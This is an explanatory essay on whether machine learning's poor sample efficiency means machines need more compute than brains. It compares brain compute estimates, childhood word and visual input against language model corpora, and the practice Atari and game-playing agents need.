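# Sample inefficiency of machine learning as a reason machines may need more compute than brains

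## What does it mean to say that machines learn less efficiently than brains?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task by adjusting themselves to examples, rather than following rules written by engineers. A learner is more sample efficient if it needs less real experience to reach the same level of performance. People are much more sample efficient than most machine learning programs. A child learns to talk from the speech around her, while a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Similar gaps exist in video games, driving and robot control.

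Some people who forecast AI progress infer from this that machines will need more computing power than brains. They reason that if a machine learns less from each piece of experience, it will have to perform more operations than a human brain before it can do what the brain does. They may be right, but the argument moves from an amount of experience to an amount of computation, and then from learning a skill to using it, and either step could be wrong. We need some terms to keep these quantities separate.

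### Operations, parameters and tokens

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it differs from FLOP as speed differs from distance. Writers shorten large numbers so that 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and they call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. FLOP counts leave out memory and the speed at which a machine can move data, which also limit what a computer can do.

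Most current AI programs are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. The weights are the model's parameters, and training sets them. In the brain, neurons roughly correspond to units, and the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons, roughly correspond to weights. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, across synapses to other neurons, and the strength of a synapse determines how much an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards firing. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses.

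A sample is one unit of real experience. For a language model, a sample is one token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. For a child, it might be one word heard, and for a game-playing program, one step played.

Training compute is all the computation used to produce a finished model, and running compute is what the model then uses to do a task. To train a language model, a computer runs it on a passage of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, and training it took about 1e19 FLOP, as much as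 labeling a billion pictures.

### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how few operations a learner needs to reach a given performance, whatever amount of data it uses. For a neural network of the ordinary kind, a simple product connects operations to samples:

training compute = number of samples × passes over each sample × FLOP per pass

Sample efficiency concerns only the number of samples, not the compute used to learn from them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two programs learn to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones, and that each ends up wrong about one mushroom in fifty. Program A has 20 labelled mushrooms and goes over each a million times, trying a different combination of colour, smell and shape on every pass. At 1,000 FLOP a pass, that takes 20 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 2e10 FLOP. Program B has 20,000 labelled mushrooms and goes over each once,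 also at 1,000 FLOP a pass, which takes 2e7 FLOP.

Program A is a thousand times more sample efficient than Program B but a thousand times less compute efficient. Which one is better depends on the prices of data and compute. A is better if each labelled mushroom takes a morning to find and an expert's fee to identify, and B is better if labelled mushrooms are free and plentiful. Language model developers have mostly been in the second situation, because copying text from the web costs them very little. Their models may need so much text partly because developers had little reason to economise on it.

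The FLOP per pass can vary too, since some learning rules compute more at each step than others. Carlsmith considered several that the brain might use. Gradient descent, the standard rule in machine learning and the one described above, takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning, because it sends one calculation forward through the network and another of roughly equal size backward. Second-order methods also take account of how the slope of the error is changing, and they need far more computation per step. A rule called node perturbation makes random changes to the network and keeps those that bring a reward. It needs less computation per step than gradient descent, but it takes longer to settle on a good answer as networks grow, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards thought that people learn from less data than it would require. If so, the brain may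 get by with less data by computing more on each sample. Neuroscientists have no agreed account of how the brain learns, so this remains a guess.

### How much computation does a brain perform?

In a study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to find. He found a range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10 per cent. The range comes mainly from counting signals. If each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. One FLOP per spike, enough to add the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving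 neuron, gives the low end of 1e13. A hundred FLOP per spike, which leaves room for complications such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades, gives the high end of 1e17.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these figures as uncertain, and there are reasons to think they could be too low or too high. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Simulating every neuron in the brain this way would take about 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times the central estimate. Carlsmith gave this limited weight, partly because it was one unpublished result and partly because a smaller network might have done as well. The figures could also be too high, because evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts within a tight limit on energy, and engineers may find ways to get the same behaviour with less compute. He found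 the arguments for lower figures more convincing.

Carlsmith's estimate concerns the performance of tasks, such as reading a description of a software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He was looking for an amount of compute that would be enough, not necessarily the smallest such amount. He compares this to a builder who wants to know whether he has enough bricks for a bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the old bridge, the builder may become confident that 100,000 are enough without knowing how many fewer would also be enough.

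Carlsmith's estimate includes the learning that brains do, such as picking up a new task over weeks or years. His best guess was that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, which keeps the total in the same range, though he counted this among the largest uncertainties. The estimate doesn't include what it takes to produce a machine that performs as well as a person. He wrote that training leading AI systems looks "comparatively inefficient" next to how the brain learns, but he treated what that training requires as a separate question. As he noted in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the hardware to run a system may be available when the data and compute to train it are not. At the time, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would have reached his central figure for the brain, but nobody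 had the software to make them perform as well as one.

### From a second to a lifetime

A training run has a total cost in FLOP, and the estimate for the brain is a rate, so a comparison between them needs a length of time. Eighteen years is about 5.7e8 seconds, and thirty-two years is about 1e9. At this level of precision both round to 1e9 seconds, which gives

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

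This is the lifetime compute, the central estimate of how many operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood. It is as uncertain as the rate used to calculate it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, used a similar figure as one starting point for her forecasts of when developers could afford to train very capable systems.

| Rate for the brain | Lifetime compute | Standing of the rate in the estimate by Carlsmith |
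|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | Low end of the plausible range |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | More likely than not enough |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 FLOP | High end of the plausible range |
| 1e21 FLOP/s | 1e30 FLOP | Less than a 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks require more |

Plausible estimates of a brain's lifetime compute span four orders of magnitude, which is enough to change whether a model has used more compute than a brain. A model trained with 1e25 FLOP has used ten times a brain's lifetime compute on the central estimate, a thousand times on the low estimate, and a tenth on the high estimate.

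The product also depends on what we choose to count. It includes everything the brain does, asleep or awake, whether that is keeping the body upright or learning French. It also counts only from birth, so it leaves out whatever evolution had already done to prepare the brain for learning.

### The argument from inefficient learning

With these quantities the argument runs as follows.

1. To learn a comparable skill, a machine needs more samples than a person.
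2. Learning from more samples takes more operations.
3. The operations that a machine needs for this exceed those that a brain performs while it learns, about 1e24 FLOP on the central estimate.
4. Therefore a machine that matches human performance takes more compute than the brain uses.

If a single learner's method stays the same, the operations it needs grow in proportion to its samples, so a model that reads twice as much text in the same way uses twice the FLOP. Between different learners, the one that needs fewer samples can need more operations, as the program with fewer samples did in the mushroom example. Brains and language models are very different learners. On the central estimate, a brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second, and in a second of conversation it hears two or three words. Suppose that a model uses 1e12 FLOP per token during training. With the FLOP that the brain performs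 in that second, the model can process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It could therefore train on a few hundred times as many words as a person hears without using more operations than the person's brain performed while listening.

Needing more samples than the brain does not by itself mean that a machine uses more total compute. That depends on how many times more samples the machine needs, how much compute it uses on each one, and where the brain's compute falls within Carlsmith's range.

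The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that training the machine takes more than 1e24 FLOP, or that the trained machine needs more than 1e15 FLOP/s to do a person's work. The premises are all about learning, so they could establish the claim about training without establishing the claim about running the machine, unless something connects the two.

There are four main ways to respond. One is to accept the argument that machines will need more compute than brains because they learn less efficiently. A forecaster who accepts it will multiply the brain's lifetime compute by some penalty for inefficient learning.

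One can also read the same gap more optimistically, as a measure of how much machine learning could improve. If a brain learns from little data with something like 1e24 FLOP, then a learning procedure at least that efficient exists, and engineers who found it might train machines with much less data and compute than they use now.

Other people doubt that the comparison is fair. Evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, and a teenager who takes driving lessons has already spent years seeing, moving and judging distances, whereas a language model's parameters usually start out as random numbers. If we count only the hours of lessons or the words a child hears, we may be comparing a complete beginner with someone who had a long head start.

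Even if the gap is real and makes training more expensive, it may matter little. Developers pay to train a model once and can then copy it and run it as often as they like, while every new person has to learn to read from the beginning.

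## How much more experience does a language model get than a person?

The argument from inefficient learning assumes that a machine needs more samples than a person. Language is a good test of this because we can count the words each receives, but published estimates vary widely. Some writers estimate that a language model gets ten thousand times as much language as a person, and others estimate a million times. People who also count visual input sometimes conclude that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the model.

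### Counting words

Nobody has recorded everything one child hears from birth to adolescence, so every total is an extrapolation. *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017) used software to estimate how much speech surrounded children between two months and four years old, from 3,213 twelve-hour recordings. They heard a few million adult words a year, according to an essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes the views of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. At that rate a child would have heard tens of millions of words by age 12. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters, round the total to 100 million by age 13.

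Detailed transcripts cover only a small part of this. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) uses recordings that 18 families made from their children's point of view. After cleaning, the transcripts contained 4.67 million words, less than a twentieth of BabyLM's figure.

Estimates for adults are higher. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words in eighteen years, close to the 200 million he gives. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites an older estimate of about 350 million words for an average person of college age. The highest of these estimates is only three and a half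 times the lowest, so the choice between them matters little given how many more words a language model gets.

A language model's experience depends on the size of its corpus, the text it learns to predict during pretraining, which is the first and broadest stage of training. Some companies that release their models' parameters also publish how much text they used. The LessWrong essay lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Companies that keep their models closed rarely publish such numbers, but Patel estimates that the leading models used between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens.

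At three quarters of a word per token, the published corpora run from

1.5e13 tokens × 0.75 = 1.1e13 words

to

4e13 tokens × 0.75 = 3e13 words.

A language model trained on 11 to 30 trillion words gets 110,000 to 300,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old who has encountered 100 million words. The ratio is 55,000 to 150,000 using Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, and about 31,000 to 86,000 using 350 million. A reasonable single figure is 100,000.

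The more extreme ratios come from using the ends of wide ranges. Feng and Frank estimate that children get 1e7 to 1e8 words and many current models get 1e12 to 1e13, so the ratio could be anywhere from ten thousand to a million. Patel writes that the difference is "close to a million fold", which would require a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens, far larger than any published corpus size. At ten trillion tokens, the bottom of his own range, the ratio would be 50,000. The LessWrong essay understates the ratio. It says that the child's words fall roughly four orders of magnitude short of a leading corpus, but the corpora in its own appendix are more than five orders of magnitude larger than 100 million.

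These ratios compare how much experience the two learners get, which may be more than they need. A model that has read 30 trillion words knows a great deal that no single person does, such as the grammar of dozens of languages and the side effects of thousands of drugs, and it needed some of the extra text to learn these things. Training models on as many words as a child encounters is a more direct test of how much they need.

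The corpus also leaves out the training done after pretraining. Patel describes companies hiring hundreds of experts for each professional skill to write example answers and marking schemes. He notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody has published totals for this stage that we could add to the count.

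*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) treats every comparison between human and machine word counts as illustrative, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Web pages differ from the speech adults address to children, and a child who hears a word is usually looking at something, touching it or trying to get it. Houghton and colleagues make a similar point, that people meet language in a rich context while a language model gets only the text. If we take that seriously, we have to count the context as well as the words.

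### Counting what the eyes send

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known attempt at this comparison in 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He gave the calculation in an interview with Lex Fridman, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and in slides for a talk at Harvard.

1. A person has two optic nerves with about a million fibres each, so two million fibres in all.
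2. Each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, so together they carry 20 million bytes a second.
3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8e7 seconds.
4. Multiplying these gives about 1.15e15 bytes.
5. A language model of the time trained on about 1e13 tokens, at two bytes each, which is 2e13 bytes.

The child has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model. LeCun added that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the model's text. He concluded that most of what people know comes from watching and acting in the world, and that a system trained only on language will lack that knowledge.

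Fridman objected that language is already compressed. People write down what they have noticed and thought worth saying, so a byte of text may hold far more useful information than a byte from the eye. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate representation of what people perceive and imagine, and that the environment is much richer. That may be right, but it doesn't answer Fridman's objection, because the calculation divides one kind of byte by the other as if they were equally useful.

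A fairer comparison would use information, meaning how much of a signal the receiver couldn't have predicted. An uncompressed film of a white wall takes up as many bytes as any other of the same length, but contains almost no information after the first frame. Ordinary scenes are also partly predictable, because neighbouring points and successive moments usually look alike.

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed pieces of guinea-pig retina the kinds of movement that occur in natural scenes and used an array of electrodes to record signals from the ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. From these recordings they estimated that the roughly 100,000 ganglion cells of a guinea-pig retina together send about 875,000 bits a second, or nearly 9 bits a second per cell. A human retina has about a million such cells, and they concluded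 that it would transmit about 10 million bits a second, roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection.

The LessWrong essay uses this result to redo LeCun's sum for a 12-year-old. It gives each fibre 10 bits a second where LeCun gave it 10 bytes, an eightfold cut. It counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the first, because the two see nearly the same scene. Twelve years contain about 2e8 waking seconds, so

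1e6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2e8 s = 2.4e15 bits.

A corpus of 4e13 tokens takes up 6.4e14 bits at two bytes per token. Text is predictable too, so it contains less information than that. The essay assumes about one bit of information per character and four characters per token, which gives 4 bits per token and 1.6e14 bits in all. On that estimate, the 12-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. If we use the stored size instead, the ratio is about 4. LeCun's assumptions, extended to age 12 and compared with his smaller corpus, would give about 170.

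The figure of 15 could easily be 3, if a human fibre carries only 2 bits a second, or 40, if the corpus has 1.5e13 tokens. Measurements of single cells vary this much. A review, *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, reports averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells but only 1.8 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. Flashes represent ordinary sights poorly, so the higher numbers are probably more accurate. But Koch and colleagues added up their cells as if each sent independent information, and any overlap between neighbours would lower the total. The calculation also doesn't account for slower repetition, such as seeing the same kitchen every morning for twelve years.

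LeCun has since revised his estimate most of the way toward this correction. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, a twentieth of his earlier rate, and that a large model trains on about 1e14 bytes of text. At that rate, a child takes in 5.8e13 bytes in 16,000 hours, which he rounds up to 1e14, about the same as the model. He now argues that a child takes in as many bytes in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years.

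These estimates also compare a person who sees with a model that only reads. Byrnes objected in a comment on the LessWrong essay that many leading models also train on images, so the comparison should include their visual data, which he guessed would add a lot. Some systems now learn mainly from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of it, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is some sixty times the roughly 16,000 hours that a four-year-old's eyes have been open.

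### Bits at the retina and tokens in the brain

Patel agrees that the senses belong in the count, but estimates that a person takes in only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood, including everything they see, hear and feel. The eyes alone send out 1.2e7 bits a second, which at 16 bits per token comes to about 280 trillion tokens over eighteen years, a thousand times Patel's figure or more. He gives no derivation, but he is probably counting the information after the brain has compressed it.

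The compression is severe. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, about 1e10 bits a second land on the retina, 1e6 leave it through the optic nerves and only 1e4 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. (Its figure for the optic nerves is about a tenth of what Koch and colleagues estimated for a human retina.) Conscious perception may run at 100 bits a second or less. Eighteen years contain about 3.8e8 waking seconds, so the stream into the cortex amounts to

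1e4 bits/s × 3.8e8 s ÷ 16 bits per token = 2.4e11 tokens,

or 240 billion, which is within Patel's range. On that count the model is well ahead again. A corpus of 4e13 tokens is 4,000 times a childhood of ten billion tokens and 80 times one of 500 billion.

It isn't obvious where we should measure the child's input. The cortex can hardly learn from what the eye discards along the way, which favours Patel's choice to count only the filtered stream. That choice also treats the two learners more alike, because a writer has already discarded most of the scene before the text reaches the model. But the eye and the pathways behind it keep what has tended to matter, and a machine that started from raw video would have to learn which parts to keep, or have engineers build that in. If we count only the filtered stream, we give the child a filter without counting what it took to produce it.

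The LessWrong essay also claims that the child's sensory stream would match or exceed a leading text corpus if we split it into tokens the way a model that handles images does. To match 4e13 tokens by age 12, a child would need to take in 200,000 tokens every waking second. Patel's estimate comes to between about 25 and 1,300 tokens per second. Nobody has settled how many tokens one second of ordinary vision equals, and much of the disagreement about the amount of human experience is about that number.

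### People who see or hear less

People who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, provide another way to test whether the sensory stream matters. Byrnes estimates that more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that vision and hearing together account for more than 99.5 per cent, though he gave these shares from memory and said that researchers dispute how to calculate them. Yet he describes people without these senses as "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except where a task depends directly on the missing sense. He argues that they would be much less so if a huge flow of sensory data were what made people intelligent.

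If his shares are right, a blind 12-year-old would have received less than 2.4e13 bits through the other senses, since the eyes would have supplied 2.4e15. The text corpus holds 1.6e14 bits, at least seven times what the blind child received and at least 13 times what a deafblind child would have received. LeCun's comparison would then no longer show that the child receives more data than the model, yet blind and deafblind children still learn to reason and use language.

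The shares may be badly off, however. According to a guess in the LessWrong essay, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position together provide about as much information as the eyes. A blind child would then still receive 2.4e15 bits, which is half of a sighted child's total and 15 times the corpus. Neither side has measured these other senses as Koch and colleagues measured the retina. Until somebody does, the argument applies most strongly to claims about vision, such as LeCun's original estimate.

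Patel makes the same argument and extends it to language. He writes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet are fully intelligent. This extension is weaker because signed languages are complete languages, and a child whose family signs may see as much conversation as a hearing child takes part in, though she will miss the talk that hearing people overhear. Patel also cites no count of the signs or words deaf people take in. Even if the true number were a tenth of his estimate for hearing people, the gap with the model would widen from a factor of about a hundred thousand to about a million, which would strengthen his case without changing the basic argument.

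The argument does show that a person can become generally intelligent without most of the bytes in LeCun's calculation. Blind children learn to talk from roughly the usual number of words, so a lack of visual input alone can't explain why a language model needs so many.

This argument doesn't show that people could do without the senses. A deafblind child can still touch things, move about and find out what happens when she pushes a cup off a table, and the people around her respond to what she does. A small amount of data that a learner chooses may be more useful than a large amount in no particular order. A commenter on the LessWrong essay observed that people can look for the information they lack and get their own mistakes corrected, whereas a model in pretraining mostly reads text that other people wrote for other purposes. The argument also leaves open whether the brain has a better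 way of learning or a better starting point, since blind and sighted children inherit much the same brain from evolution.

The table gives the ratio under each way of counting and shows whether the model or the person gets more experience. "Corpus" alone refers to the published corpora of 1.5e13 to 4e13 tokens.

| What we count | Person | Model | Who gets more, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
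| Words by age 13 (BabyLM) | 1e8 words | Corpus, 1.1e13 to 3e13 words | Model, 110,000 to 300,000 times |
| Words by adulthood (Patel) | 2e8 words | Corpus, 1.1e13 to 3e13 words | Model, 55,000 to 150,000 times |
| Words by college age (Houghton and colleagues) | 3.5e8 words | Corpus, 1.1e13 to 3e13 words | Model, 31,000 to 86,000 times |
| Words, widest range (Feng and Frank) | 1e7 to 1e8 words | 1e12 to 1e13 words | Model, 10,000 to 1,000,000 times |
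| Optic-nerve bytes by age 4 (LeCun, 2024) | 1.15e15 bytes | 2e13 bytes | Child, 57 times |
| Optic-nerve bytes by age 4 (LeCun, later) | about 1e14 bytes | about 1e14 bytes | About equal |
| Information from the retina by age 12, text at stored size | 2.4e15 bits | 6.4e14 bits | Child, 4 times |
| Information from the retina by age 12, information in the text | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | Child, 15 times |
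| All senses by adulthood, after compression (Patel) | 1e10 to 5e11 tokens | 4e13 tokens | Model, 80 to 4,000 times |
| Hours of watching by age 4 | 16,000 hours | More than 1e6 hours (V-JEPA 2) | Model, more than 60 times |
| Blind child by age 12, on the shares from Byrnes | Less than 2.4e13 bits | 1.6e14 bits | Model, at least 7 times |
| Deafblind child by age 12, on the shares from Byrnes | Less than 1.2e13 bits | 1.6e14 bits | Model, at least 13 times |

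## How much more practice do machines need to learn games, driving and robot control?

Word counts are hard to compare because a language model learns a great deal that no child does. Games allow a cleaner test because a person and a program can play the same game under the same rules, and the score measures what each has learned. Most game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards such as points, and adjusts itself to repeat the actions that led to rewards.

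### The early record

DQN, an agent that DeepMind described in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from the images on the screen. It played each game for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours at 60 frames a second. The professional tester whose scores served as the human standard had practised each game for about two hours. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, put DQN's median result at 96 per cent of the human score, so it needed several hundred times as much practice to do about as well.

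The gap was larger in harder games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and played 21 million games in training. Ye and colleagues estimated that a professional playing about five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), a person would need tens of thousands of years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2.

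AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, these come to 18.5 years of play. It then improved by playing against copies and variants of itself. DeepMind's paper doesn't state how many years of games this took, but the LessWrong essay derives a figure from the training set-up. Twelve groups of machines trained for 44 days. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, so it generated about 25,000 new ones. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average, which gives

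12 × 25,000 steps/s × 0.369 s × 44 days × 86,400 s/day = 4.2e11 seconds,

or about 13,300 years. This total covers a whole league of agents, and each of the twelve groups played about 1,100 years of it. According to the essay, a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play.

Ajeya Cotra puts AlphaStar's practice at 10,000 lifetimes. Dividing 13,300 years of play by 10,000 gives about 11,700 hours per lifetime, or four years of playing eight hours a day. Her figure therefore fits if a lifetime means all the practice a professional might do, but not if it means an eighteen-year childhood, because 13,300 years contain only about 740 of those.

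These agents practised in simulators that ran much faster than real time, so giving them more experience took only more computation. As with web text, their developers had little reason to limit how much they used.

### Two hours of Atari

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) limited an agent to 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. This test, called Atari 100k, gives a machine about as much practice as the human tester had.

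Researchers put the games on a common scale with the formula

human-normalized score = (agent − random player) ÷ (person − random player).

In Breakout, a random player scores 1.7 and the person 30.5, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets a human-normalized score of 0.5, and an agent that matches the person gets 1.

Kaiser and colleagues noted that people can learn Atari games in minutes, and suggested that this is partly because they can predict what will happen in them. A player who sees a ball knows that it will roll or bounce. The researchers built an agent, SimPLe, that learns a simulator of the game, called a world model, to make similar predictions.

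1. The agent plays the real game, at first by choosing random actions, and records what happens.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the agent's action.
3. The agent practises inside this network. It usually starts afresh from a recorded frame every 50 steps, because small errors in the predicted images build up.
4. The agent returns to the real game, plays better than before, and collects 6,400 more steps for the network to learn from.

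SimPLe went through this loop 15 times. It took 15.2 million steps in the simulated game, or 152 for every real step. The simulated steps would last about 280 hours at normal speed, and Byrnes thinks a comparison with people should count such practice. SimPLe's median score was only 0.144, and it beat the person in two of the 26 games. Other researchers soon found that Rainbow, a successor to DQN without a world model, could do as well if they tuned it for short training. Each was better in 13 games, so SimPLe's results alone didn't show that simulated practice was useful.

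Stronger evidence came two years later from Ye and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero. It compresses each frame into a list of numbers and learns how an action changes them, rather than predicting whole images. Before it moves, it tries out possible sequences of actions inside this model and favours the ones that turn out well. An earlier agent, MuZero, already did this but learned its model only from rewards, values and moves. With two hours of play, its median score was 0.227.

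EfficientZero differed from MuZero in three ways. It learned to match its prediction of the next state to the state computed from the actual next frame, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step instead of one reward. It predicted the total reward over the next few steps, because it is easier to see that a player will miss the ball in Pong than to predict the exact frame in which the point is lost. It also used its current model to re-estimate the value of experience that earlier, worse versions of the agent had collected. With these changes it reached a mean score of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, and became the first agent to pass the human score on both after two hours of play.

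Agents can also do well without practising in a simulator. BBF, from Schwarzer and colleagues, learns only from real play but reuses it heavily. It adjusts its network eight times every step, whereas DQN did so once every four steps, so BBF makes 32 times as many adjustments. Networks that reuse data this often tend to fit their early experience too closely, so BBF periodically resets some of its parameters and relearns from its stored play. It also uses a much larger network than DQN and learns to predict its own future internal states. It trained in about ten hours on half of one graphics processor. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF scored about as well after two hours of play as DQN did after 256, though they also say that DQN had 500 times as much data. BBF therefore needed between 130 and 500 times less practice than DQN.

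*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to robot-like control tasks and raised its Atari scores to a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286. It beat the person in 15 of the 26 games.

Later agents have mostly caught up with these results without passing them. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reported a median of 0.713. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reported 0.978, with its agent ahead of the person in 13 games. An agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) won 14 games with a median of 1.045. This was the best result among the twelve agents in the paper's table, which leaves out EfficientZero V2.

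| Agent | Year | Real play per game | Mean | Median | Games ahead of the person, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 926 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 | not given |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 2 hours | 0.443 | 0.144 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 2 hours | 1.943 | 1.090 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2 hours | 2.247 | 0.917 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2 hours | 2.428 | 1.286 | 15 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.566 | 0.713 | not given |
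| Agent with controlled bootstrapping | 2026 | 2 hours | 1.799 | 1.045 | 14 |

Further gains have also required much more compute. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network side by side and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This raised the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about eight times the compute. Making a single network equally large instead lowered the score to 0.72 and took 14 times BBF's compute.

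### Games that people still win

Agents fail badly at some games, which the averages don't show. EfficientZero V2 scored 400 in Breakout, almost fourteen times the human result on the normalized scale, and scores like this raise the mean. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100, while the human player scored nearly 70,000. Wang and colleagues compared nine agents, and the human player beat all of them in nine of the games.

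| Game | Person | Best agent | Normalized score of that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.7 (CURL) | 0.90 |
| BattleZone | 37,188 | 24,460 (BBF) | 0.63 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 2,385 (BBF) | 0.54 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 11,161 (DreamerV3) | 0.34 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 (EfficientZero V2) | 0.29 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 (EfficientZero V2) | 0.19 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 245 (BBF) | 0.14 |
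| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 (EfficientZero V2) | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 882 (DreamerV3) | 0.01 |

The LessWrong essay explains most of these by what the games require. In Private Eye, Seaquest and Frostbite, points may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has trouble identifying those actions. In Alien, Amidar, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, the player has to explore a maze systematically. Freeway gives points only when the player has crossed the whole road. As *DyMoDreamer* explains, an agent that starts with random moves will almost never cross within its two hours, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. EfficientZero V2 scored zero on Freeway. The games that agents win comfortably are mostly fast arcade games with frequent rewards.

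People have an advantage in the slow games because they guess what is going on before they score. For example, they see a road with traffic and try to get across. Much of what they guess comes from experience outside the game.

More practice can make up for the lack of such guesses. Agent57, which gives itself extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human standard in all 57 games of a larger Atari collection. But Schwarzer and colleagues noted that agents had reached human level on all 26 games of Atari 100k only with dramatically more than two hours of play. For the hardest games, researchers still give agents as much practice as DQN had. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tested a new agent, Wayfarer, over 200 million frames a game.

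Atari 100k also somewhat overstates how efficiently machines learn, because its 26 games need little memory or advanced exploration. Schwarzer and colleagues found the 29 other games they tested significantly harder. BBF still matched DQN on those games with far less data, so its success on the 26 wasn't only the result of tuning.

Language models bring much more general knowledge to a game, but that doesn't necessarily make them learn it quickly. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested them on 100 games made for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest median score, about 12 on a scale where the typical person gets 100, and GPT-5.2 scored about 11. In two minutes of play, the models usually made some progress, but much more slowly than people, and they failed completely at several games. They did about as badly in games that need little coordination in space and time, so slow reactions can't be the whole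 explanation.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

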